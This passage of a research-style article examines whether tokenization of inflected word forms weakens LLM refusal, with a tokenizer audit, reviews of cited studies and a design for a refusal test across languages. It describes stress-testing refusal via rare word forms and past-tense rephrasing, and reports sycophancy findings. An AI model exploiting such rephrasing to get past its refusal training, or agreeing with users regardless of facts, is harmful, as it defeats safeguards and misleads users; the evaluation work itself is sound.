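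To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. In *talona* ("as a house"), which is not in the training text, the first merge joins *o* and *n*, although the *o* belongs to the stem and the *n* to the ending *-na*. The word becomes *talon · a*, so the model receives the token for "of the house" followed by *a*. *Taloon* ("into the house") becomes *talo · on*, which by chance is cut where the ending begins, but the ending has the same token as the word for "is".

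A model can still understand a badly cut word. The tokenizer normally cuts *talona* the same way every time, so a model that has seen enough examples can learn what *talon · a* means. Models can also often reassemble a split word internally. Any problems should be worst for forms that are both badly cut and rare.

### Auditing a paradigm

The audit starts with a list of the word's forms. For a Finnish noun, the list can be nearly complete, at least if it leaves out possessive endings. A single Turkish root may have millions of forms, so the tester has to take a sample, preferably with both common and rare forms. The tester then marks the true boundary between stem and ending in each form. Words with a changing stem, such as *vesi*, are harder to divide than *talo*, and the tester should consult a linguist or a published word list to settle such cases.

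Next, the tester puts each form into an ordinary sentence, tokenizes it and notes which tokens cover the form. The sentence is needed because many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, so a form may be one token in the middle of a sentence but several at the start of a line. A capital letter can also cause a form to be split.

Three measures then describe the result. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. For $n$ forms $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a tokenizer $T$, where $|T(w_i)|$ is the number of tokens in form $w_i$:

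$$\text{fertility} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |T(w_i)| \qquad \text{share kept whole} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(|T(w_i)| = 1\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third measure compares the tokenizer's cuts with the true boundaries. Recall is the share of true boundaries at which the tokenizer cuts, and precision is the share of its cuts that fall on a true boundary.

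Here is the audit for seven singular forms of *talo*, using the toy tokenizer above. A real tokenizer would cut them differently.

| Form | True division | Tokens | Number | Cut at the true boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *talo* | talo | talo | 1 | (no boundary) |
| *talon* | talo-n | talon | 1 | no |
| *taloa* | talo-a | talo · a | 2 | yes |
| *talossa* | talo-ssa | talo · s · s · a | 4 | yes |
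| *talosta* | talo-sta | talo · s · ta | 3 | yes |
| *taloon* | talo-on | talo · on | 2 | yes |
| *talona* | talo-na | talon · a | 2 | no |

The seven forms take 15 tokens, so fertility is 15/7, or about 2.1 tokens per form. Two of the seven forms (29%) remain whole, as single tokens. The tokenizer makes eight cuts, four of which fall on true boundaries, so precision is 50%. There are six true boundaries, so recall is 67%.

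*Talon* counts as a miss because it is a single token, which is probably the best outcome for a common form, while *talona* counts as one because it is cut in the wrong place. It therefore makes sense to report whole forms separately and to look at the table as well as the averages. Fertility loses even more detail, because *taloon* and *talona* both have two tokens but only *taloon* has a token for the stem.

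*Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring the share of words a tokenizer keeps whole, because the average number of tokens per word doesn't show which words the vocabulary covers. On 1,000 common words per language, six widely used tokenizers kept English words whole most of the time and split Hindi words the most. A list of common words would miss most rare case forms, so a test of inflection needs its own list.

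These measures are more reliable for comparisons within a language than between languages. By Chiu's figures, the Llama 3.1 tokenizer uses 1.7 times as many tokens per character in German as in English, 2.2 times as many in Turkish and 4.8 times as many in Russian. Most of the gap between Russian and Turkish presumably comes from the Cyrillic alphabet rather than from grammar. Chiu partly attributes the Turkish figure to letters with diacritics, which take more bytes. Comparing two forms of the same Finnish word, such as *talo* and *talossa*, avoids most of these spelling effects, but not all, since some Finnish endings contain *ä* and others don't.

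### Do badly placed cuts explain weaker performance?

Models might do worse in languages such as Finnish and Turkish because tokenizers cut through word endings. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested this explanation. They first confirmed the performance gap. Across 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) was higher for agglutinative languages than for fusional ones, even when the models had the same size and number of training tokens.

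They then built MorphScore, a measure with word lists for 22 languages, including Turkish, Hungarian and Basque but not Finnish, Polish or German. Each word has one marked boundary, usually between stem and ending. A word scores 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of any other cuts. Words that the tokenizer leaves whole are not scored. The toy tokenizer would score 4 out of 5, or 80%, on the *talo* forms. The lists leave out words whose stem changes, so a form like *veden* would not qualify.

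The result went against the hypothesis. Agglutinative languages averaged about 66% and fusional ones about 53%, so tokenizers placed cuts better in the languages with worse performance. MorphScore also had no significant relationship with perplexity, but that regression had only 15 data points and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Arnett and Bergen found that the amount of text was a better explanation. Some languages need more bytes than others to express the same content, so equal amounts of data in bytes or tokens can contain unequal amounts of information. In Goldfish, another set of models, the developers had corrected for this, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its morphology.

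Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute both the measure and the conclusion. A tokenizer that cut every word into single letters would get a perfect MorphScore, because the score doesn't penalise extra cuts. It also ignores every boundary after the first ending. They illustrate this with the Turkish *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb), which divides into *araba-lar-ı*:

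| Tokens | True boundaries found | MorphScore |
|---|---|---|
| araba · lar · ı | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| araba · ları | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| arabalar · ı | 1 of 2 | 0 |

The last two cuts are equally incomplete but get opposite scores. The omission matters most for agglutinative languages, where a long word can have several endings in a row and one misplaced cut can spoil two of them.

Poelman and colleagues therefore measured all boundaries, using the monolingual Goldfish tokenizers. The last two columns cover only words with at least three parts. All figures are percentages.

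| Language | Precision | Recall | Recall, stem and first ending | Recall, between endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.65 | 62.44 | 86.18 | 44.82 |
| German | 28.27 | 61.64 | 88.68 | 17.89 |
| Polish | 23.91 | 41.29 | 57.14 | 52.78 |
| Finnish | 19.43 | 35.35 | 37.20 | 19.85 |
| Hungarian | 47.22 | 69.58 | 71.20 | 44.21 |
| Turkish | 74.34 | 34.25 | 33.10 | 28.31 |

Even a tokenizer made only for Finnish misses about two-thirds of the true boundaries, and about four in five of its cuts are in the wrong place. Results for Hungarian, which builds words in a similar way, are far better on both measures. The Turkish row comes from a different and much smaller word list, so comparing it with the others is risky. In all six languages, the tokenizer misses boundaries between endings more often than the first boundary, so an audit of *ev-ler-imiz-den* ("from our houses") should check all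 three boundaries.

There are also strong objections to the conclusion about data. The three tests of alignment, efficiency and data size used different sets of languages, and only three languages appeared in all of them. The last test also changed the tokenizers, vocabulary size and training text. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap, and a p-value of 0.077 is weak evidence that no gap exists. Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity between languages at all. In their example, a Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on a sentence, while an English model has 22 on one translation of it and 18 on another, equally good one, so which model is "better" depends on which translation is used.

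They suggest a different reason why agglutinative languages might be harder to model. In proceedings of the European Parliament, the average token had 7.14 different neighbours within words in Finnish, 4.74 in Polish and 2.12 in English, so a model of Finnish has more possible continuations to predict among. They haven't yet shown that this causes the gap.

It is therefore still unclear whether badly placed cuts harm a model, and by how much. All of this work also concerns how well models predict text, and a model could be worse at predicting the next piece of a Finnish word and still understand the whole word. A low boundary score is a reason to test a form, but not evidence that refusal will fail on it.

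### Changing the cuts and keeping the text

A more direct approach is to leave the text alone and change only the cuts. The toy vocabulary can spell *talon* in eight ways, including *talon*, *tal · on*, *talo · n* and five single letters. The tokenizer always produces the single token *talon*, which is the canonical tokenization, but a tester with access to an open model can feed the model any of the other seven.

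*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) did this in 27 languages, including Hungarian, Basque, Slovak, Croatian and German but not Finnish, Turkish or Polish. It used six sets of harmless tasks, covering school mathematics, finding answers in a passage, and multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge, common sense and reading. For each prompt, it sampled at random from all possible tokenizations, using five seeds, and also tried splitting the text into single characters. The table gives the average score with canonical tokenization and how much of that score each model lost.

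| Model | Canonical score | Relative drop, random cuts | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

These are relative drops, so a fall from 80 to 60 would count as 25%. Earlier work found that models handle such changes well in English, and Ghosh and Jyothi show that this doesn't extend to all languages. Llama's loss is large, but all three models still solved most of what they had solved before. Size seems to help a little. When the task was finding answers in a passage, the drop was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

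Random cuts usually produce more tokens, so the longer input might explain the lower accuracy. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with random tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy barely changed in English, from 88.0% to 87.9%, but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 45.6% to 41.1% in Basque. The position of the cuts therefore affects accuracy independently of their number.

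The many endings in Hungarian and Basque don't seem to explain their results. Slovak and Croatian, which have six or seven cases, lost 3.1 points each, but so did Dutch, which has almost no case endings. French gained slightly. If inflection made a language sensitive, Slovak should have lost more points than Dutch.

Ghosh and Jyothi point to fragmentation, reporting larger drops where the tokenizer already splits words into more pieces. Their statistical support for this is weaker than the claim. They used regressions on individual science questions in four languages to test whether a question with more tokens per word was more likely to go wrong after retokenization. The coefficient was −1.11 in English and −0.97 in Chinese, but only −0.14 in Basque and −0.15 in Italian, so the link was weakest in two languages with more inflection than English. The regressions also compare questions within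 a language, so they can't show why one language is more sensitive than another.

The main analysis also leaves out the most fragmented languages. Qwen3's tokenizer already cuts Telugu and Gujarati almost into single characters, so little is left to change, and scores in these languages moved by less than two points. A small drop can therefore mean either that a model is robust or that its normal input is already in tiny pieces.

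They also tried to remove the sensitivity by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Each question appeared up to 30 times with different cuts. The best mix raised canonical accuracy across all languages from 78.3% to 81.8%, and accuracy with random cuts from 71.8% to 74.8%. The relative drop was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it, so the model got better at the task without becoming less sensitive to the cuts, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the training an effective mitigation. Repeating the canonical version 30 times increased the drop to 9.4%, which training on varied cuts avoided.

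These results are also hard to apply to word forms because the model has almost never seen a random tokenization. Its training text was always cut the canonical way, and when a user types *talossa*, the model receives the canonical tokens, however fragmented they are. The experiment shows that models depend on familiar cuts, but it probably overstates the effect of a form that is merely uncommon. It also measured exam scores, and the same may not hold for refusal, although Ghosh and Jyothi cite work in English in which segmentation alone could get a model past its safeguards.

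### Fertility and agreement with users

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that tokenization weakens alignment. They tested six models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. The tests covered 38 languages and 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic and language.

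The models didn't write anything. For each prompt, Shah and colleagues prepared one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or declines. If a user says that eating only meat is best, for example, the first answer praises the diet and the second recommends a balanced one. They scored each answer by how probable the model finds its wording, averaged so that length doesn't matter. If an answer has $n$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability of its token number $k$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens, then

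$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

The sycophancy rate is the percentage of prompts for which the agreeing answer scores higher. Shah and colleagues grouped the languages by how much training data each has. Their "zero-shot" group is Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia, which instruction training hardly covers.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
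|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The rise from left to right was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Shah and colleagues also compared each language's sycophancy rate with its fertility. They report strong positive correlations in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, but not in Gemma 3 or in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. From these correlations they draw the causal conclusion that an inefficient tokenizer "permanently caps the safety potential of a language".

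The evidence doesn't support wording that strong. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from the statistics of its training text, so a language with little text tends to have high fertility and also to be learned poorly by the model. Either could produce the correlation. Their regression doesn't separate the two, because it includes resource group, language family and script but not fertility. Adding family and script does explain more of the variation, but there are ten families and eighteen scripts for only 38 languages. Many scripts therefore belong to a single language, and the fit would improve almost whatever the cause. The results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M don't separate the two explanations either. Shah and colleagues credit these models' better results in Indian languages to suitable tokenizers, but they also say that both models had more training in those languages.

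In Chiu's data, the strength of the link between fertility and exam scores depends heavily on how one accounts for training text. Across seven models and eleven languages, higher fertility went with lower scores on a multilingual exam, though not quite significantly (p = 0.065). Controlling for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language, a rough stand-in for training data, weakened the link further (p = 0.14). Controlling instead for the share of the vocabulary in each language's script made it highly significant (p < 0.001). The share of words kept whole predicted exam scores under each of these controls, so it is worth recording alongside fertility. Chiu describes all of these findings as correlational, and they concern exam scores rather than refusals.

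Fertility is also a poor measure for the languages where sycophancy was highest. It counts tokens between spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so a "word" can be a whole phrase. Chiu makes the same point about Thai, where fertility reached 53.9 with the GPT-2 tokenizer.

The forced choice may add a bias. An agreeing answer tends to repeat the user's words, while a disagreeing one needs new words. A model with poor Lao can still copy Lao text, so it may favour the agreeing answer even without a tendency to please the user. Shah and colleagues chose the method so that a model's poor writing would not affect the result, and it doesn't, but poor comprehension still can.

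Agreement rates were mostly lowest in the high-resource group, which includes Turkish, Polish, Czech and Russian, all languages with rich inflection. Several models agreed with users on more than 70% of the safety-critical prompts in Khmer and Lao, which have practically no inflection. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect if rich inflection raised agreement rates. None of these figures is a refusal rate, because a model can flatter a user's opinion about tax and still refuse to help with fraud.

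A better test of the causal claim would use models that differ only in their tokenizers. Chiu cites a project by Altıntaş and colleagues that trained 14 such models. Giving models like these the same refusal training and then the same requests would show whether the tokenizer affects refusals.

A tester who can't train models faces the same overlap on a smaller scale. Byte-pair encoding keeps frequent strings whole, so within Finnish, too, the split forms are mostly the rare ones. If a model refuses requests with *talon*-like forms more often than requests with *talona*-like forms, the cause could be how the tokenizer cuts the forms or how rare they are. The audit should record how often each form occurs in a large body of text. The most useful comparisons are between two forms that are about equally rare, one that the tokenizer cuts at its ending and one that it cuts through its stem.

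## Building a test that changes only the word form

A tokenizer audit shows which forms of a word are rare or badly split into tokens, but only a test on the model can show whether it refuses requests containing those forms less often. Ideally, the test would change only the word's ending, but grammar usually requires other changes too, so the test needs comparisons that separate their effect from that of the ending.

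### Choosing languages in pairs

A test in one language can find a form gap, but a second language helps explain it. If a model refuses less often when Croatian nouns take unusual endings, the cause could be the endings or the model's weak Croatian in general. Comparing Croatian with a language that has about as much training text but little inflection helps separate these causes, because weak knowledge of the language should affect results in both.

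Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, give training shares for Llama 2, an open Meta model from 2023, which yield three such pairs:

| Pair | Share of Llama 2's training data | Noun cases | Other large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, Spanish | 0.13%, 0.13% | six, none | alphabet |
| Ukrainian, Vietnamese | 0.07%, 0.08% | seven, none | alphabet, language family |
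| Croatian, Danish | 0.01%, 0.02% | seven, none except a possessive *-s* | Danish is closer to English |

The shares are rounded, so the true Danish share could be anywhere from almost the same as the Croatian share to up to five times as large. They also apply only to Llama 2, and most developers don't publish such figures for current models.

Where the training text is public, a tester can measure its size directly. Poelman and colleagues point out that morphology and tokenization distort counts of characters, words and tokens, and that counting sentences is safer. Another option is to correct for what Arnett and Bergen call the byte premium. If a language needs three times as many bytes as English for the same content, 30 megabytes of text in that language should count as 10.

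A tester can also measure how inflected a language is, which is more informative than a label such as "agglutinative". *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses several published measures. The simplest is mean paradigm size, which is the number of distinct word forms in a text divided by the number of dictionary words they belong to.

The test would also benefit from two languages with similar grammar but different amounts of training text, such as Polish and Slovenian. If a form gap appeared in Slovenian but not in Polish, case endings alone could not be the cause.

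### Requests the model refuses and understands

The base requests should be plain ones that the model normally refuses, because a request it already answers can't show whether a changed word form weakens the refusal. But selecting requests this way can create a false gap. Suppose a model refuses every request 90% of the time, whatever the word form. A tester tries 200 base requests once each and keeps the 180 or so that the model refused. The base refusal rate is now 100% because of the selection, but the model still refuses the changed forms 90% of the time, so the tester sees a 10-point gap that doesn't exist. To avoid this, the tester should rerun the selected base requests and use only the new answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, rerunning won't help, and the tester should instead select requests using a wording that doesn't appear in the test.

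The test should try several nouns as fillers in each sentence template. Neuwinger and colleagues found that testing only one filler per template missed about half of the templates for which at least one filler produced an unsafe answer.

The tester then has to show that the model understands each request in every form. Asking for a translation may trigger a refusal, so a safer check is to ask, in a separate conversation, which of four topics the sentence is about or what the dictionary form of the noun is.

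This check is needed because a model that handles *talossa* may not handle a word with five endings. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a Turkish or Finnish stem with a jumbled list of endings and asked for the finished word. GPT-4 scored about 43 percentage points below native speakers in Turkish and 41 below in Finnish, and its Turkish score fell almost to zero as the number of endings rose towards seven. Building words is harder than understanding them, though, and GPT-4 did better when it only had to judge whether a form was valid. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The study's Turkish test set has about 150 words for each number of endings from one to seven, and a refusal test could use a similar spread to show where comprehension begins to fail.

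### Producing and checking the forms

Three kinds of tool can generate a paradigm. UniMorph is a database in which each entry gives a dictionary word, one of its forms and that form's grammatical features. It covers 183 languages, according to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to build grammar tests. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) describes the current major release, which also divides words into their parts for 16 languages. These divisions help with the tokenizer audit.

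A database can't contain every technical term or new compound. A morphological analyser, a program that uses a language's rules to split a word into its stem and endings, is better for these. Many analysers can also run in reverse to produce word forms. Ismayilzada and colleagues used omorfi and UralicNLP to split Finnish words into pieces, then marked by hand which pieces were stems and which were endings or prefixes.

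The third option is a model trained to inflect words. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, report that one such tool, UnimorphInflect, covers 55 languages, with accuracy above 90% in many of them but only 23% in Arabic. They listed the forms for their own experiments by hand. Such tools may also make most of their errors on rare forms. *Contextualization of Morphological Inflection* (2019) found that a model choosing noun cases from context did better on common cases than on rare ones, and did much worse in languages with free word order, such as Polish. If a tool's errors are mainly on rare forms, the test will show a gap for those forms even if the model being tested refuses every request with a correct form.

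Whatever the tool, the tester should compare the actual strings and not just the case labels. German *Haus* is the same in the nominative, accusative and dative, so switching between these cases does not change the noun in the model's input.

Native speakers then need to judge whether they would write each sentence this way and whether a good answer to the original would also answer this version. Automatic checks are a poor substitute. Neuwinger and colleagues used a language model to check German grammar and found that most of the errors it flagged were not errors. Semenov and Sennrich found that grammar-correction programs for Russian and Czech mostly caught spelling mistakes and missed agreement errors. The probability a model assigned to a sentence also did not reliably indicate whether it was grammatical.

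Finnish or Polish speakers are still needed even if a language model writes the sentences directly in those languages instead of translating them from English. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026), text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B wrote directly in other languages showed some of the statistical traces of translated text. To get natural German and Spanish instructions for this experiment, Valentini and colleagues had native speakers memorise the task and then describe it in their own words. The same method would work for writing base requests.

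Each harmful request also needs a harmless twin in every form. If the model refuses both less often in a changed form, it has become less ready to refuse in general, but if it refuses only the harmful one less often, it is distinguishing harm less well. The twin's noun should decline in the same way as the harmful noun, be about as common, and split into about as many tokens. The twin request must also be clearly harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal only on requests that a model can answer fully, which they separate from requests where a good answer would have to leave something out. Their human raters still often disputed the "harmless" label, so native speakers should check the twins too.

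### When the case changes, so does the sentence

Changing a noun's case usually requires changing the sentence around it. To use *taloon* instead of *talon*, for example, the tester has to turn *Miten maalaan talon?* ("How do I paint a house?") into something like *Miten saan taloon uuden maalipinnan?* ("How do I get a new coat of paint onto a house?"). If the model refused a harmful request less often after such a change, the cause could be the ending, the verb or another new word.

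A few forms avoid the problem because the language allows two endings in the same place. German has *des Buches* and *des Buchs*, both "of the book", and Finnish has *omenoiden* and *omenoitten*, both "of the apples". In Turkish, the verb after a plural subject can be plural or singular, so *oğlanlar yürüyorlar* and *oğlanlar yürüyor* both mean "the boys are walking". In the annotated text that Jumelet and colleagues used, 84% of plural subjects that came before their verb took a singular verb. They treat this as a difficulty because their benchmark needs one correct and one incorrect sentence in each pair. Such pairs suit a refusal test because only the ending changes.

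Jumelet and colleagues also collected forms from annotated text, and they discarded a form as a likely error if another with the same features was more than three times as common. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would remove many legitimate variants. Pairs of such variants also cover only small changes, so they can't replace tests of forms like *taloon*.

For most forms, then, the tester needs extra versions that each change only some of the same things:

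| Version | Harmless example | What differs from the base request |
|---|---|---|
| Base request | *Miten maalaan talon?* | |
| Changed form | *Miten saan taloon uuden maalipinnan?* | sentence and noun ending |
| Paraphrase with the same noun form | *Anna ohjeet talon maalaamiseen.* | sentence only |
| English base | "How do I paint a house?" | language |
| English version of the changed sentence | "How do I get a new coat of paint onto a house?" | language and sentence |
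| Retokenized base | *Miten maalaan talon?* with the noun cut as *talo · n* | tokens only |

The Finnish paraphrase shows how much refusal varies when the sentence changes but the noun does not. A single paraphrase might be unusually easy or hard to refuse, so it is fairer to compare several paraphrases with several sentences that use the changed form.

The English version shows whether the new sentence is itself a less alarming way to ask. "How do I get a new coat of paint onto a house?" is less direct than "How do I paint a house?", and a harmful request with similar wording might draw fewer refusals in any language. But rewording may reduce refusals less in English than in Finnish, because training data contains more English text and far more English refusals. Translating both sentences into Danish, the low-inflection partner language, gives an estimate of the effect of rewording in a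 language with less training data, without adding a case ending.

Retokenization, which is possible only with an open model, tests whether splitting the noun is enough to weaken refusal. The tester splits the noun in the base request into as many tokens as the changed form has and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. If refusal holds, splitting alone probably doesn't explain weaker refusal of the changed form. A drop is harder to interpret because the model has hardly ever seen the noun split this way. That unfamiliarity could have caused the drop, so the tester still wouldn't know whether the normal tokens of a rare form have the same effect.

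### Calculating the gap

Let $R_L(\text{base})$ be the percentage of base requests that the model refuses in language $L$, and $R_L(\text{changed})$ the percentage it refuses in the changed version. In English, "changed" means the English version of the changed sentence. The form gap and its comparison with English are:

$$G_L = R_L(\text{base}) - R_L(\text{changed})$$

$$D = G_L - G_{\text{English}}$$

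A positive $D$ means that the change lowered refusal more in language $L$ than in English. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| | Finnish | Danish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base request refused | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Changed version refused | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Gap $G_L$ | 12 points | 7 points | 4 points |

The Finnish form gap is 12 points, but the same rewording produces a 4-point gap in English, so $D$ is 12 − 4 = 8 points. The gap in Danish is 7 points, so comparing Finnish with Danish leaves only 12 − 7 = 5 points. Comparing Finnish only with English would therefore have attributed to the case ending 3 points that probably come from rewording a request in a less familiar language.

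Suppose also that the model refuses 90% of the Finnish paraphrases that keep the noun's form. Rewording then accounts for 94 − 90 = 4 points of the 12-point drop, and the changed ending accounts for the other 8, which matches the comparison with English. If the model refuses 93% of the retokenized base requests, retokenizing alone lowers the refusal rate by only 1 point. Finally, suppose it refuses 4% of the harmless twins in the base version and 3% in the changed one. The model then answers harmless requests only slightly more often, so the 12-point drop mostly reflects a change in how it treats harmful ones.

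These comparisons depend partly on the choice of scale. The share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse rises from 3% to 7% in English (a factor of 2.3), from 7% to 14% in Danish (a factor of 2), and from 6% to 18% in Finnish (a factor of 3). Finnish still has the largest increase by this measure, but Danish no longer looks worse than English. A published test should therefore include the separate rates as well as $D$.

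### Why slots break in inflected languages

A tester with hundreds of requests will want to use templates, such as "How do I repair an old [object]?" In English, almost any noun fits. In Polish, the template might become *Jak naprawić stary [object]?*, which is correct with *rower* (bicycle). But *lodówka* (refrigerator) is feminine and has a separate object form, so the sentence needs *starą lodówkę*. Inserting the dictionary form gives *stary lodówka*, with both words wrong. The verb can also depend on the inserted word. In one of Semenov and Sennrich's Russian examples, a template with the masculine form of "was born" was filled with the name of a woman, the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

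Translation systems have the same problem when users require a particular term. *Modeling Target-side Inflection in Placeholder Translation* (2021) notes that systems traditionally insert the term without considering its context, and instead trains a model to inflect it from its dictionary form. However, the experiment translated from Japanese into English, and morphologically rich languages were left to future work.

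The most precise remedy is to store every form a template may need. Hlavnova and Ruder's system lists the forms of each word, labelled by features such as gender and number, and the template specifies which words must agree. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar method for factual questions in 23 languages. Its Russian template for "was born in" has masculine, feminine and neuter versions of the verb and marks the case that the place name must take. Native speakers judged 88% of its prompts natural and grammatical, and most of the errors came from awkward wording rather than the automatic inflection. This approach takes the most preparation, but it lets the tester choose each ending.

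A language model can instead write the whole sentence around the filler. Neuwinger and colleagues did this for MSafeTemp, their template-based collection of prompts, after simple insertion had produced ungrammatical sentences. When they compared the sentences with the templates to recover the fillers, 14% to 18% of the recovered pieces also contained an inflected neighbouring word, so a new noun often affects the words around it. Rewriting gives fluent prompts, but it can also change wording the tester meant to hold constant. Semenov and Sennrich found that Google Translate, given a whole sentence, sometimes added an explanation, for example that an ambiguous title was a film. A similar addition to a harmful request could make the harm more obvious, and so make refusal more likely for reasons unrelated to the word's ending.

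The easiest option is to design templates so that the slot always takes the same case. *NLG vs. Templates* gives an English example: "*N* iterations were run" fails when *N* is 1, but "Number of iterations run: *N*" always works. A Finnish version could be *Kohde: talo. Miten se maalataan?* ("Object: house. How does one paint it?"), where the noun stays in its dictionary form. This works for testing many topics in one form, but not for testing case, because the noun's form has to vary. Stored forms are therefore best for the changed versions, and a language model's rewritings are more useful for paraphrases, once a speaker has checked them.

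### Forms that translation leaves out

One might hope to get varied forms by simply translating many English requests. But translation systems tend to favour whatever is common. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, trained three kinds of system on proceedings of the European Parliament, then had them translate the English side of the same text, which should be the easiest case. They counted the four forms of the French word for "president" in the original French and in the translations:

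| Text | *président* (masc. sing.) | *présidents* (masc. plural) | *présidente* (fem. sing.) | *présidentes* (fem. plural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original French | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 |
| Older neural system (LSTM) | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 |

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, kept the common forms at nearly their original frequency. It lost more than half of the feminine singulars and all of the feminine plurals. An average over the whole vocabulary barely shows this. Vanmassenhove and colleagues calculated the entropy of each word's forms,

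$$H = -\sum_f p_f \log p_f$$

where $p_f$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have form $f$. It is zero if only one form occurs and rises as the forms become more numerous and more evenly used. The average for French fell only from 0.752 in the original to 0.731 in the transformer's output.

These were small systems, and French nouns have no cases. Language models seem to do better. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites work by Kong and Macken in which language models wrote more varied text than specialised translation systems, though the text was still easy to tell from human writing. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that the preference for frequent forms carries over to multilingual language models and can remove rare forms that the grammar requires. How much current models lose in Finnish or Turkish is an open question,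 but a tester can check a particular test set by counting how often each case occurs in it.

Such a count would also help readers interpret the existing benchmarks. For instance, Qwen3.5 27B almost never gave an unsafe answer to MSafeTemp's translated requests. If the language model that wrote those requests mostly used common endings, this result is little evidence of how Qwen responds to rare ones.

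### Recognising faulty items in the results

Some bad sentences will get past every check, and they can distort a comparison considerably. Semenov and Sennrich measured this distortion in a test of factual knowledge rather than refusals. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the beginning of a sentence and recorded how often it ranked the correct ending above up to 50 wrong ones. One version of the test used filled templates from MLAMA, a widely used benchmark, and the other used Google's translations of whole sentences.

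| Language | Filled template | Whole-sentence translation |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% |

Tests with faulty templates underestimated the model's knowledge by up to 9 points in the Slavic languages. Wrong endings can't be the only cause, because the largest gains were in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little or no inflection. In those languages, the translation helped mostly because its word choice was better. The extra explanations that Google added probably also account for part of the gain.

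In one Czech example, a faulty template translated "capital" as *kapitál*, which means money. The model was right 52% of the time when naming a country's capital, but 79% of the time when naming the country from its capital. This resembled a known weakness of language models, which often learn a fact in one direction only. With the right word for "capital city", the scores were 89% and 83%, and most of the difference disappeared.

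A bad item in a refusal test could look like a form gap in the same way. A tester should suspect the items if the whole gap comes from one or two sentence frames, if a frame fails with every feminine noun but with no masculine one, or if the model also gives confused answers to the harmless twin. It is also a warning sign if several unrelated models fail on the same item, though a difficult but correct form could cause that too. The tester can send these items back to native speakers without the refusal results, mixed with items that caused no trouble. Otherwise, it would be easy to find fault only with the sentences that produced a gap and remove the effect from the test.

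## What changed word endings do to models and classifiers

Until someone runs such a test, the closest evidence about refusal comes from English, where verbs still change form for tense. Studies of harm classifiers and of harmless tasks are less direct, but some cover inflected languages.

### English requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, compared 100 harmful requests with past-tense versions of them. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt drew an unsafe answer. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama 3 8B.

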